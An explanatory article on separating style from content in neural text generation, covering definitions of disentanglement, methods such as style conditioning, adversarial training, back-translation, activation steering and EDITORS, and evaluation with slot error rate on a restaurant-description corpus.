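# Separating style from content in neural text generation, and testing whether a model does it

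## What it means to separate style from content

The content of a text is its meaning, and its style is how that meaning is expressed through word choice, syntax and tone. A text generator, today nearly always a neural network, separates the two if its user can change either one without changing the other. Researchers call this disentanglement. A company might want it so that a chatbot can sound warmer without promising anything new. It matters more for a program that rewrites medical documents in plain English.

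*Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (Oraby, Reed and colleagues, 2018) starts from meaning representations, which are structured lists of facts that a generator has to put into words. One list describes a coffee shop called The Eagle that serves English food at high prices, has an average customer rating, welcomes families, and is in the city centre near a Burger King. The paper gives two renderings of this list. One reads like a guidebook and presents the shop to families as "a high priced option for English food". The other is chattier. It opens with "Let's see what we can find on The Eagle", calls the place "kid friendly" and "expensive", and ends with "you see?". Both include all eight facts, but the rating differs slightly. It is "average" in the list, three stars in the guidebook version, and a "somewhat average rating" in the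 chatty one.

Text style transfer starts from a finished text instead of a list of facts. The system rewrites the text in another style and should keep the content. In *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey of the field, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) give the example of turning "Come and sit!" into "Please consider taking a seat." An attribute is any labelled property of a text that someone asks a system to change, such as formality or sentiment (whether the text is positive or negative). The system models p(x′ | a′, x), the probability of a new sentence x′ given the source sentence x and the wanted attribute value a′, which is "formal" in this example.

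Content is harder to identify in style transfer than in generation from a list of facts. Harrison, Reed and colleagues (2019) point out in *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* that when the input is itself text, its meaning and style are already mixed.

### Three claims under one name

A report that a model "disentangles" style from content can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

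(a) Let G(c, s) be the text that a generator produces from content c and style setting s. The generator has output control if G(c, formal) and G(c, chatty) both express exactly c, and if changing c doesn't change how formal G(c, formal) is.

(b) Separation can also mean that style and content have separate internal codes. Many generators have an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from those numbers. The claim is that some of these numbers carry the content and that nobody could work out the style from them.

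(c) Generalisation. Output control also holds for pairs of style and content that never occurred together in training.

A model can control the style of its output without separating style from content in its code. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) argue this in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*. They define a code z as disentangled from an attribute y if y cannot be recovered from z, but they don't require this of their own model. Its code can retain the old attribute as long as the decoder overwrites it with the requested one. Their model produced better rewrites than systems designed to remove the attribute from the code. They also tested one model whose training was meant to remove the attribute, using a probe, a classifier trained afterwards on the model's codes. The probe could still recover the sentiment.

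The implication also fails in the other direction. Suppose an encoder turns every sentence into a row of zeros. No one can read style from the zeros, so the code passes, but it has lost the content too. Even with a good content code, the output can have the wrong style if the decoder ignores the style setting, or the wrong content if the decoder has learned to write about pubs whenever the setting is "chatty".

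Generalisation is output control over a wider set of pairs, so showing that a model generalises also shows that it has control over those pairs. But a model can have control over the pairs it is tested on without generalising. For example, a program that stores 100 restaurants in two styles, 200 sentences in all, and looks up the right one on request has perfect control over those 200 pairs but can't describe any other restaurant. A neural network can also score well partly by behaving like a lookup table if the test pairs resemble the training pairs. A harder test would use only pubs as training examples of the chatty style, then ask the model for a chatty description of a coffee shop. In *Neural MultiVoice Models for Expressing Novel Personalities in Dialog*, Oraby, Reed and colleagues (2018) tested new styles instead, by asking for blends of two personalities that the model had seen only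 separately in training. In most cases, content errors became more frequent.

Separate codes might well help a decoder generalise, since it could reuse what it learned about each part. They do not ensure generalisation, because the decoder was still trained only on the pairs in the training data. They are not necessary for it either, because an overwriting decoder may also work well on a new pair. Someone choosing a model to write customer messages therefore needs output control on new pairs and need not consider the internal codes. The codes matter to someone who wants to use them for another purpose, such as passing on what a document says while hiding who wrote it.

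### Why ordinary text mixes the two

Parallel texts, in which the same content appears in several styles, are rare. Most training data is whatever people happened to write, and writers differ in subject as well as style.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, have a convenient notation for this. Each author a has a content distribution C_a, which gives the probability that a writes about content c, and an expression distribution S_a(t | c), which gives the probability that a, with c to convey, writes the text t. Wang and colleagues identify the author's style with S_a. Neither distribution is open to inspection. What a reader sees is their mixture:

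T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c)

If the set of contents is countable, this is a weighted sum in which each term is the chance that the author picks a given content times the chance that the author then writes t.

A made-up example shows how mixing style with content can mislead. Anna and Ben have identical styles. Each puts an exclamation mark in 50% of texts about football and in 10% of texts about tax. Anna writes about football 80% of the time and Ben 20%, and both write about tax the rest of the time. Exclamation marks appear in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of Anna's texts and in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% of Ben's. This difference comes entirely from C, since S is the same for both, but someone who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that Anna has the more excitable style.

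With the same numbers, even a perfect content code, which records the topic and nothing else, would not satisfy the claim about separate codes. Given equal numbers of texts by each author, a guesser who answers "Anna" for football and "Ben" for tax will be right 80% of the time, so by the definition the code has leaked the author. The only way to reduce that to 50% is to erase the topic, which the code is supposed to keep. The claim can therefore be tested fairly only on texts in which each style covers the same spread of content. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen raise a similar concern in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* about measures of style that learn from authorship. An author tends to return to certain topics, so the measure may pick up topic.

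In *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to sort sentences into gothic novels, philosophy and pulp science fiction. Accuracy was 86% with everything but proper names available, 80% with only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 75% with those words masked, so either set of words alone was enough to classify most sentences. When three doctoral students in English literature judged machine rewrites from one genre into another, they picked the intended genre only about a fifth of the time, which is below chance. They were reacting to key words. Gero and colleagues call this the "vampires in space" problem, because a reader notices the vampire however good the science-fiction syntax is.

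### Two definitions of style

Jin and colleagues compare two common definitions of style and content. The linguistic definition treats meaning as content and the manner of expressing it as style. The data-driven definition starts with two sets of text, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and treats whatever stays constant across them as content and whatever varies as style. In the notation above, the data-driven definition counts every difference between two observed distributions T as style, including differences that come entirely from C, so Anna's football would be part of her style.

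The data-driven definition can be defended on practical grounds. Neural networks need large corpora, and star ratings already provide labels, whereas nobody has compiled a large corpus of, say, cheerful prose. *Text Style Transfer*, a second survey, adds that most existing methods work on any labelled dataset, whether the label is formality or political slant. However, *Text Style Transfer* (2020) calls it arguable whether sentiment is a style. Jin and colleagues use "style" and "attribute" interchangeably, as the field does, but they list sentiment, topic and party politics under "content preferences".

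The dispute over sentiment is easiest to judge from an example in which Subramanian and colleagues' model turns an annoyed social media post into a relaxed one. In the original, the writer complains that getting a speeding ticket 50 feet from work is not how they wanted to start the month. In the model's version, the writer has started the month the way they wanted, with a haircut and then a cold foot massage.

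The rewrite fails by the linguistic definition because it changes what happened to the author. Subramanian and colleagues define content as anything in the sentence "which does not depend on the attributes", and by that definition it is much less clear that the rewrite fails. Annoyed people post about speeding tickets more than relaxed people do. If the ticket depends on the mood, it isn't content, and the model may replace it. This definition is coherent, but it makes a sentence's content depend on which other sentences are in the corpus, and it leaves very little that a rewrite could get wrong.

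Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, reserve "style transfer" for rewrites that paraphrase the input and call the rest "attribute transfer". This distinction seems right for anyone who cares whether the facts are preserved. In the restaurant data, the customer rating is one of the eight facts about The Eagle, so a generator that changed it from average to excellent would have made an error, even though the task on the review data is to make that kind of change.

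One consequence is that results on sentiment generalize poorly to other styles. In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) found a persistent trade-off between changing the sentiment, keeping the content and writing fluently. They concluded that their systems could not usefully separate style from content, at least for sentiment. That qualification matters because a system can hardly reverse an opinion while keeping what the sentence asserts, so failure on sentiment is weak evidence of failure on other styles. Good scores on sentiment are equally weak evidence that a model can separate formality from content. A better definition of style does not fix the models, though. Formality is about as uncontroversial a style as there is, yet when Krishna and colleagues asked people to judge formality rewrites from two leading systems, one of them from Subramanian and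 colleagues, fewer than 25% of the outputs passed as paraphrases.

Small words such as "but" are hard to classify under both definitions. Harrison and colleagues treat contrast as a style: the same facts about a restaurant can come with or without "but it is not child-friendly". Replacing "and" with "but" doesn't change the circumstances in which the sentence is true, but it tells the reader that the writer considers this a drawback. A couple looking for a quiet dinner would have written "and". Oraby and colleagues, at the same university laboratory, took their training sentences from PERSONAGE, an older generator that allows for contrast as a relation between items of content, so work from one laboratory has treated "but" as both style and content.

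The choice of "but" also depends on the facts. A model has to learn that a price and a rating can contrast while a name cannot, and that one value must be favorable and the other unfavorable. If all the facts are favorable, there is nothing to contrast, so even a perfect generator could not use this style for all content.

Hedges are hard to classify as style or content. In the restaurant data, "I think that" and "I guess" are style markers, and one personality says "I think that The Eagle is a coffee shop", which misleads nobody. Oraby and colleagues note, however, that a hedge such as "sort of" softens a claim, and how strongly someone claims something is often what matters most. A nurse would need to respond differently to "I think the patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is allergic to penicillin". The linguistic definition doesn't clearly settle whether hedges are style,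 because "I think" has a meaning as well as a tone. The data-driven definition counts hedges as style if they happen to be more common in one set of texts than in the other.

Gero and colleagues provide the extreme case, defining style as counts of small grammatical words and constructions, and content as everything left after removing the listed words. "And", "or", "yet" and "but" share one counter, although "or" changes what the writer is claiming. "No" and "not" share another. In one of their examples, a gothic sentence containing "all this will appear a dream" becomes a science-fiction sentence beginning "he wasn't a little while", with a negation added as part of the style. Such counts are good for telling authors apart, which is what scholars of literary style designed them for, but they don't ensure that a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

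### The objection that no two wordings mean the same

If "but" differs in meaning from "and", and "three star" from "average", perhaps every change of wording changes the meaning a little, and there is no content to hold constant. The literary critic Graham Hough suspected this in 1969. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some linguists consider style and meaning inseparable.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier argued that no two terms have exactly the same meaning, but in *The Status of Style* (1975) he maintains that style can still be distinguished from content. The distinction requires "only that what is said may vary nonconcomitantly with ways of saying", meaning that the two need not change together. People can say very nearly the same thing in very different ways, and very different things in much the same way. Style and content can therefore be treated as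 two variables, even if changing one always changes the other slightly.

*A reconception of meaning* (1993) challenges this premise, contending that Goodman's proof fails because it in effect relies on contexts that quote the word itself, which Goodman had excluded. For example, a sentence about how many letters a word has can become false when a synonym replaces the word. This objection leaves intact the more useful part of Goodman's view, that likeness of meaning comes in degrees and that two expressions are alike with respect to the contexts that matter.

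Goodman's second argument, which is more awkward for anyone building tests, is that some differences in style are differences in what a text says. One historian of the Renaissance writes about battles, another about the arts, and a critic would count that choice as part of each historian's style. In the earlier notation, part of C_a is then also part of style. Goodman considers treating battles and arts as two ways of writing about something larger, the Renaissance. He is wary of this because it seems to give up the contrast between what is said and how it is said, and he concludes that style includes some features of each. The idea is still useful for designing a test. If the content specification c is "the Renaissance", the choice to write about battles is part of S(t | c), but if c is one particular battle, that choice is part of C. Whoever writes c therefore decides where the line between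 the two distributions falls by choosing how detailed to make it.

Linguists had a parallel argument at about the same time. William Labov had built a method on the sociolinguistic variable, a point at which speakers have two or more ways of saying the same thing and the choice carries social information. This works well for sounds, because "working" and "workin'" are the same word. In the 1970s researchers extended the method to grammar, and Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, asked how far it could be extended. Her best-known case was the choice of verb forms in Spanish *si* ("if") clauses, where form and meaning vary together. Labov answered that two sentences could count as equivalent if they described the same state of affairs. Romaine (1981), in *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, replied to both and called the extension from sounds to syntax incoherent.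 A later commentary on studies of variation, *some parallels accidental and expected*, treats Lavandera's problem as a standing challenge.

Lavandera framed the question in terms of function, asking what people say things for. This suggests the most workable reply to the objection, which is that whether two texts are the same depends on the purpose. "Three star" and "average" may be the same to a hungry tourist but different to a hotel inspector. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, concede this when they require the content of a rewrite to be similar to the original "for some definition of 'similar'". Krishna and colleagues use quasi-paraphrase, a deliberately loose standard of equivalence, and look for style in the choices it leaves open.

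Anyone testing a model should write down what must not change before seeing the outputs, because after reading a fluent rewrite it is easy to decide that the speeding ticket was never important. For The Eagle, the note might require all eight facts and no others, accept "three star" for "average", let "I think" and "but" be added or dropped, and forbid a stray "not". For a doctor's letter in plain English, the note would also require the hedges to stay. If the note protects every shade of meaning, only an exact copy will pass and the style can't vary. If it protects only the topic of how somebody's month began, the haircut and the foot massage will pass.

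## How generators are given separate control over style

### Style as an extra input

The simplest way to control a generator's style is to supply the style as an input. An ordinary language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. A conditioned model also receives a style signal s, so the probability that it turns a list of facts x into a text y of m words is

p(y | x, s) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵐ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, s)

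Each training text has a style label. If the label helps predict the words, the model learns to use it, and the user can then choose a style by setting the label. Papers often write c for the style label, but here c stands for content.

Harrison and colleagues compared three places to put s. The designer can add it to the list of facts as one more token, as though "style: chatty" were a ninth fact about The Eagle. Or every fact can carry it, so that "price: high" becomes "price: high, chatty". Or the facts stay as they are and the decoder receives s afresh at every word, which makes its internal state at step t

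hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁ ; dₜ ; s])

Here LSTM is a kind of network for sequences, wₜ₋₁ is the previous word, dₜ is a weighted average of the encoded facts, and the semicolons join the three lists of numbers end to end. No placement of the style signal was best on every measure on the restaurant data. The signal can also be much more detailed than one label. One experiment added 36 on/off settings, including one for exclamation marks and one for tag questions such as "you see?".

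Conditioning a generator on style labels is meant to control its output, but it can also be used to test whether the model generalises to new combinations of labels. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a conditioned model on 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, labelled for properties such as theme, sentiment and personal voice. They then removed all 75,421 training sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model, and had it generate sentences with that combination. Every output was personal, and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model that had seen the combination in training.

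That is a good design, and anyone with labelled data can copy it. Its weak point is the labels. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and the same rule was used to score the outputs, so a perfect score means that the model had learned to write "I" or "my". The result was weaker on another label, which human judges assessed. They were shown pairs of generated sentences and asked which one a professional critic wrote. A majority of the judges picked the intended sentence in 72.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

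Gero and colleagues remove what they define as style from the input. Their model receives the remaining words plus the style counts, and learns to rebuild the original sentence. "He hit her car" and "She hit his car" then become the same input, which contains "hit", "car", and counts of one masculine and one feminine word. That input doesn't show who hit whose car. Some of the style controls work much better than others. When Gero and colleagues changed one count at a time by up to three, the output had exactly the requested number of conjunctions in 94% of cases, but exactly the requested number of subordinate clauses in only 24%.

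The training objective of a conditioned model doesn't require the facts to stay the same when the style s changes. If the chatty examples in the training data tend to leave out the price, the model will learn to leave it out when writing in a chatty style. A test should therefore hold the content x fixed, try every value of s, and count the facts in each output.

### Training the encoder against a discriminator

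When the input is a finished sentence, its old style comes in with it. Adversarial training tries to stop that style at the encoder, so it aims at separate codes. The encoder e turns a sentence x into a code e(x), and a second network, the discriminator D, tries to read the sentence's attribute a from that code. The two have opposed objectives. The discriminator adjusts its own weights to minimise

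L_D = −E[log D(a | e(x))]

while the encoder and the decoder d minimise

L = −E[log p_d(x | e(x), a)] − λ L_D

E is the average over the training data. The first term of L rewards the decoder for rebuilding the sentence from the code and the attribute. Subtracting λ L_D rewards the encoder when the discriminator does badly. Since the decoder receives a as a separate input, the encoder can in principle leave a out of the code without making the sentence harder to rebuild. To restyle a sentence, the user gives the decoder a different attribute, a′.

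A small λ leaves style in the encoder's output, while a large one may cause the encoder to remove content too. If the attribute is correlated with topic, as authorship is for Anna and Ben, the encoder has to remove the topic to stop the discriminator from predicting the attribute. The discriminator can also fail because the encoder changes at every step, as the probe results of Subramanian and colleagues suggest. A test therefore needs a probe trained after the encoder has stopped changing.

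The objective also doesn't train the decoder to combine a code with a new attribute, so a test has to check the outputs as well as the codes.

### Back-translation

Subramanian and colleagues drop the discriminator and train the model on rewriting itself. Their loss has two terms:

L = λ_AE Σ −log p_d(x | e(x_c), a) + λ_BT Σ −log p_d(x | e(x′), a), where x′ = d(e(x), a′)

In the first term, x_c is a damaged copy of x, with some words missing and others out of order, and the model has to restore the original. If the missing word is "delicious", the label "positive" helps the decoder predict it, so training encourages the decoder to attend to the label.

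The second term uses back-translation, a technique from machine translation. If x is a positive review, the model first rewrites it as a negative review x′, then has to recover x from x′ and the label "positive". Over many such examples, the decoder learns to replace the input's attribute with the one in the label and keep everything else, because the input is negative but the correct output is positive.

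This method aims only to control the output. Adding an adversarial term to the model did not help. On full-length reviews, accuracy on the requested attribute fell from 87% to 86%, and word overlap with the source fell from 54.5 to 45.5 out of 100.

The model also lets users adjust how literally it rewrites. The encoder produces one vector per word, and a pooling step merges the vectors of neighbouring words before they reach the decoder, which makes word-for-word copying harder. On short restaurant reviews, changing the pooling and one other setting lowered accuracy from 87% to 74% and raised overlap with human rewrites from 14.6 to 31.2. Copying the input unchanged scores 30.6 on the same overlap measure, so the increase is little evidence of better rewriting.

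A more serious flaw is that the loss rewards recovering x even when x′ has a different meaning. Suppose the model always turns relaxed posts about haircuts into annoyed posts about speeding tickets, and always turns those back into the original posts. The round trip is perfect, so the loss is low. A tester has to compare x with x′ directly to see whether the content changed.

### Paraphrasing into neutral text first

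STRAP, the system of Krishna and colleagues, goes through a neutral version of the sentence. A paraphrasing model f_para rewrites every sentence x of a style i as z = f_para(x), which ought to lose most of the style. For each style, a second model fᵢ then learns to turn z back into x, and in doing so learns to put that style in. To move a new sentence into style j, the system computes

x′ = f_j(f_para(x))

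The paraphraser has to change a sentence a lot to remove its style. Krishna and colleagues started with 50 million pairs of paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words, kept too much of the word order or differed too much in meaning, which left 75,000. In formality transfer, the full system produced the target style more often than a version whose paraphraser was trained without the filters for variety, but its outputs were less similar to reference rewrites, scoring 72.5 against 79.5.

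STRAP is designed mainly to control output, but its intermediate paraphrase, z, is also a kind of content code. Because z is in English, a tester can read it and find the step at which content was lost. In one case, "little straws of carbon" became "straw" in the paraphrase, so the restyling model could not restore the carbon. In another, the paraphrase was fine, but the Shakespeare model turned a place called Ray Hubbard's into "the house of the Dukedom".

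A classifier can still often identify the original style from the supposedly neutral paraphrases. One that identified 11 styles with 88.9% accuracy on the original texts reached 42.5% on the paraphrases, and 65.8% after it was retrained on paraphrases. Part of the remaining accuracy must come from subject matter, since the styles included the Bible and Twitter, and a faithful paraphrase of a Bible verse keeps the verse's subject. When texts differ in both subject and style, it is impossible to tell how much of the 65.8% is due to style that the paraphrasing failed to remove.

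### Prompting and steering

With a large language model, the user can ask for a style or show a sample of it. This is also conditioning, with the signal in words, and it aims at output control in any style the user thinks of. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, gave two open models, with three and four billion parameters, a Reddit post to rewrite and a sample by another user to imitate. With the Llama model, a plain instruction to imitate the sample beat every other method on all three measures of style. It did so largely by copying the sample, and the outputs were on average 23 times as long as the original posts. When the prompt had the model describe the sample's style first, it copied much less but matched the style less closely. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the result is little evidence of what a leading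 model would do, but it shows that a test with a style sample must check whether the output copies words from the sample.

Steering changes the numbers inside the model instead of the text it reads. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer works on. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic recipe. For each layer, average the activations over texts in the target style, average them over texts in contrasting styles, and subtract:

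v = h̄(target) − h̄(contrast)

One method adds a multiple of a style vector v to the model's activations h as it generates text: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The method assumes that a style corresponds roughly to one direction in the activations, and that this direction is the same whatever the text is about.

The main danger is that a style vector also captures content that happens to accompany the style in the samples. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for how formal a text is and one for how much it concerns law. The formal samples average (2, 3), because many are contracts, and the informal ones average (0, 1), so the style vector is the difference, (2, 2). Adding it to a holiday postcard at (0, 0) raises both the postcard's formality and its legal content by 2. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026)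 tested how much this matters by planting a topic in the training data. Plain steering became 46% less effective, compared with 12% when they first projected the vector onto directions in which the target concept varied and other classes did not.

Tran and colleagues address the same problem by matching content. They have a model rewrite the sample with one aspect of its style reversed, for example making figurative language literal, and keep the content the same. The difference between the two texts' activations gives a vector for that aspect, and they merge the vectors for several aspects. The rewriting model could not always change one aspect at a time. According to an AI judge, the intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites aimed at vocabulary, but in only 25.5% of those aimed at structure. Still, people preferred the steered outputs to those of TinyStyler, a system trained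 for the task, in 114 of the 185 comparisons that had a winner.

The other difficulty is choosing the steering strength, α. The style score peaked at an α of about 0.5, and similarity to the source fell sharply at higher values. Tran and colleagues therefore search for the best α for each text. The search penalises repetition and large departures from the unsteered model's output, but it does not compare the facts in the steered text with those in the source.

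A fixed vector pushes every text the same way. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, had earlier computed a new direction for each sentence. They take its code z, ask a classifier C how far z is from the wanted attribute a′, and move z in the direction that most reduces the classifier's loss L_C:

z* = z − w ∇_z L_C(C(z), a′)

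They repeat this until the classifier accepts the code, trying small step sizes w first to change the code as little as possible. But a small change in the code can still change the meaning a lot, and the classifier may accept the new code even if the sentence's style hasn't changed. Any test should therefore use a different classifier, applied to the finished text. They used one, and it found the requested sentiment in 95.4% of the rewritten Yelp reviews.

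The broadest evidence on steering is discouraging. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 traits in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Bullet points and a formal tone worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay form did not. Many traits became much weaker when vectors extracted from answers to short questions, such as how to make good coffee, were applied to summaries and emails. Adding a second vector lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, and with four vectors most ways of combining them left no visible trait. The study scored style and coherence but not whether the summaries stayed accurate, so even its successes don't show that steering can change style while preserving content.

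### EDITORS

EDITORS (Editing LoRA Subspaces), a five-step method from November 2026, removes content directions and then trains on what is left, rather than adding a style direction. Wang and colleagues devised the notation C_a and S_a for this method.

1. A language model rewrites every training passage as short neutral statements. An evasive conversation in a novel by Edward Phillips Oppenheim becomes a list with items such as "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him."
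2. The program trains a diagnostic adapter on these statements. An adapter is a small addition ΔW to a weight matrix W that itself stays frozen. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, which makes it cheap to train.
3. Singular value decomposition factors the adapter as ΔW = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and Σ gives the strength of the adapter's response to each. The program keeps the k strongest, calls them V, and discards the adapter.
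4. It computes P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. VVᵀx is the part of an activation x that lies in the k directions, so Px is the rest. In the toy example, if V is the direction for law, P turns (2, 3) into (2, 0).
5. It trains a new style adapter ΔW_s on the original passages, with Px in place of x, so that the layer computes h = (W + ΔW_s)Px.

Wang and colleagues also remove the k directions from the frozen weights W. Two alternatives, constraining only the new adapter and projecting the adapter's weights after training, did worse at recognising authors. They attribute the first alternative's weakness to content that still gets in through W.

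The model can still follow instructions about content because the projection leaves much of the content information in place. It applies only to certain inputs in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to each other, and k is at most 16 in the reported experiments, while the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 dimensions. The projection is meant to make it harder for the style adapter to learn an author's favourite subjects, C_a, so that it learns S_a instead. EDITORS therefore aims for output control and generalisation, and only partly for separate codes.

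Wang and colleagues first tested whether EDITORS helps a model identify the author of a passage. With 50 news reporters, accuracy was 80.4%, against 67.3% for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 bloggers it was 83.8% against 65.3%, and with 30 literary authors 82.3% against 75.7%. The paper's headline gain of up to 29 points is for the literary authors and compares EDITORS with earlier published systems. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the gain for those authors is under 7 points. Across seven base models, the average improvement over ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 3.1 to 19.0 points.

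These gains are weaker evidence of separation than they look, because the style adapter for this task starts from a warm-up adapter trained on the original passages, including their content. Without the warm-up, accuracy falls to 66.8%, 62.1% and 73.3%, slightly below plain fine-tuning in all three cases. Less training may explain some of the fall, but projection alone evidently doesn't produce the improvement.

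Imitation is a more direct test, and EDITORS uses no warm-up for it. Each system wrote 210 passages, one in the style of each of the 30 literary authors for each of seven one-sentence briefs, such as "A group works together to survive after getting stranded." Many briefs were outside the author's usual subjects, so the test also gives evidence of how well the systems generalise. StyleTunedLM fine-tunes a model on the authors' texts, while ASTRAPOP and StoryTrans are style-transfer systems.

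| System | Recognised as the target author (%) | Content preserved (0–100) | Overlap with the author's training texts (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StoryTrans | 13.4 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| ASTRAPOP | 46.0 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| StyleTunedLM | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

GPT-4 followed the brief but not the author's style, though it is several generations old and a current model might do better. EDITORS has the best balance of style and content, but there are reasons to discount both of its leading scores. Six classifiers judged the style, and four of them were EDITORS models. EDITORS still came first on two independent style measures, but with only 22.7% and 19.5% of its passages recognised as the author's. The AI judges of content were told to accept a passage if the brief's idea appeared anywhere in it. One passage got full marks for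 including the stranded group from its brief, although it also introduced two Canadians and a narrator who says he is a tramp. With a brief of nine words, the model chooses nearly all the content itself.

The last column checks for memorisation using BLEU, which here measures how many short word sequences a passage shares with the author's training texts. Wang and colleagues treat a score above 40 as a strong sign of memorisation. EDITORS is well below that and StyleTunedLM is above it. With the warm-up, EDITORS's BLEU was 45.6 and its content score fell to 39.2, while its style score hardly changed, so recognisable style can evidently come from reused phrases. Long verbatim copying was rare in both systems. The longest copied stretch was 44 characters for EDITORS and 51 for StyleTunedLM, compared with 1,934 for ASTRAPOP.

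The method depends on the assumption that most of the variation in content lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, meaning that a few directions capture it. One piece of evidence is that, in four base models, the diagnostic adapter answered factual questions about the passages better than the others did. This shows that the adapter learned the facts, but not that its few strongest directions contain them. Also, ΔW contains only what training changed, so content that the frozen model already handled well may not appear in it.

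The other evidence comes from varying k. As k rose from 4 to 16, the content score rose from 54.7 to 69.5 and overlap with the training texts fell from 29.4 to 25.1, as the assumption predicts. But any restriction on the adapter might reduce memorisation, so removing 16 random directions would be a useful control.

Style must also lie mostly outside the subspace, or the projection will remove it too. If the direction for a style is (1, 0) and the direction for content is (0.6, 0.8), projecting out the content leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter than the original style vector. Wang and colleagues found that the style score changed little as k grew, which suggests that the projection removed little style. But four of the six judges apply the same kind of projection to their input, so they may not detect the style that it removes.

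## Testing a generator when the intended meaning is known

A generator that starts from a list of facts is easiest to test for output control, because the tester knows what every output should say. Oraby and colleagues set up such a test in 2018, in which they asked for each restaurant description in several styles. Harrison and colleagues repeated it with better models a year later. Although their networks are tiny and long out of date, the test is still useful to learn from because anyone can calculate its measures by hand and see where they go wrong.

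### The restaurant corpus

Oraby and colleagues built PersonageNLG, the corpus behind both studies, entirely from machine-generated text. They used PERSONAGE to turn 3,784 lists of facts from the E2E Generation Challenge, a public competition for text generators, into 88,855 descriptions, 17,771 in each of five styles. The styles imitate personality types from psychology: agreeable, disagreeable, conscientious, unconscientious and extravert.

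PERSONAGE has 36 style parameters. Some control how it joins facts, for instance with a full stop, "with" or "also". Others control markers such as "you know", "damn", "I see" and "kind of". When a model trained on the corpus described a pub called Fitzbillies in the disagreeable style, it used five sentences and ended with "It is an Italian place. It is a pub." In the extravert style, it put the same facts into one sentence ending in "you know".

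With artificial sentences, the tester knows which parameters were switched on for each text, and the topic can't reveal the style because every style covers the same kinds of restaurant. But the styles are narrow. Oraby and colleagues disabled PERSONAGE's options for choosing content and vocabulary, so the styles differ only in how statements are joined and which markers, such as "damn", are added. A model can master these styles without learning most of what makes a person sound disagreeable.

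The test set has 278 new lists, with one reference text per list in each style, or 1,390 in all. The new lists are longer than those in training: 72% contain seven or eight facts, compared with 7% of the training lists. The individual facts are still familiar, because the training data includes many cheap places and many riverside places, and placeholders replace the names. UC Santa Cruz offers the corpus for download as two CSV files, one for training and one for testing.

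### Slot error rate

A slot is one item in the list of facts, such as the price. Harrison and colleagues count four kinds of content error. A substitution gives a slot the wrong value, a deletion leaves the slot out, a repeat mentions it twice, and a hallucination adds a slot that was not in the list. With N slots in the list, the slot error rate is

SER = (S + D + R + H) / N

One of their published outputs makes a good exercise. The model had to describe The Eagle in the unconscientious style, and its answer begins "Yeah, I don't know. Mmhm". The list differs slightly from the earlier one because The Eagle is now cheap and by the river.

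| Fact to express | Wording in the output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Name: The Eagle | "The Eagle" | none |
| Type: coffee shop | "a coffee shop" | none |
| Food: English | "an English place" | none |
| Price: cheap | "cheap" | none |
| Rating: average | "an average rating" | none |
| Area: riverside | "kind of in riverside" | none |
| Family-friendly: yes | missing | deletion |
| Near: Burger King | "kind of near Burger King" | none |

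The slot error rate is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 8 = .125. The output uses the name three times, but the extra mentions don't count as repeats here because sentences need subjects. A tester has to settle such rules in advance. A model's rate is the average over its outputs. The rate for a single bad output can exceed 1, because a text can contain more errors than there are facts.

### Entropy and marker correlation

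Neural generators tend to flatten the variety in their training data. To measure this, both studies use Shannon text entropy, computed over all the single words, pairs and triples of neighbouring words in a set of outputs:

H = −Σₐ (kₐ / N) log₂(kₐ / N)

Here kₐ is the number of times term a occurs, and N is now the total number of occurrences of all terms. If a model uses four phrases equally often, H is 2 bits. If it uses one 70% of the time and the others 10% each, H falls to 1.36 bits.

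Entropy measures how much the wording varies, and marker correlation checks whether it varies in the requested way. For each style, count every marker and average the counts over the reference texts, which gives xᵢ for marker i. Do the same for the model's outputs to get yᵢ. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The score is 1 if the model uses the same markers as the references in the same proportions, and about 0 if its marker use is unrelated to theirs. The same calculation works for the ways of joining facts.

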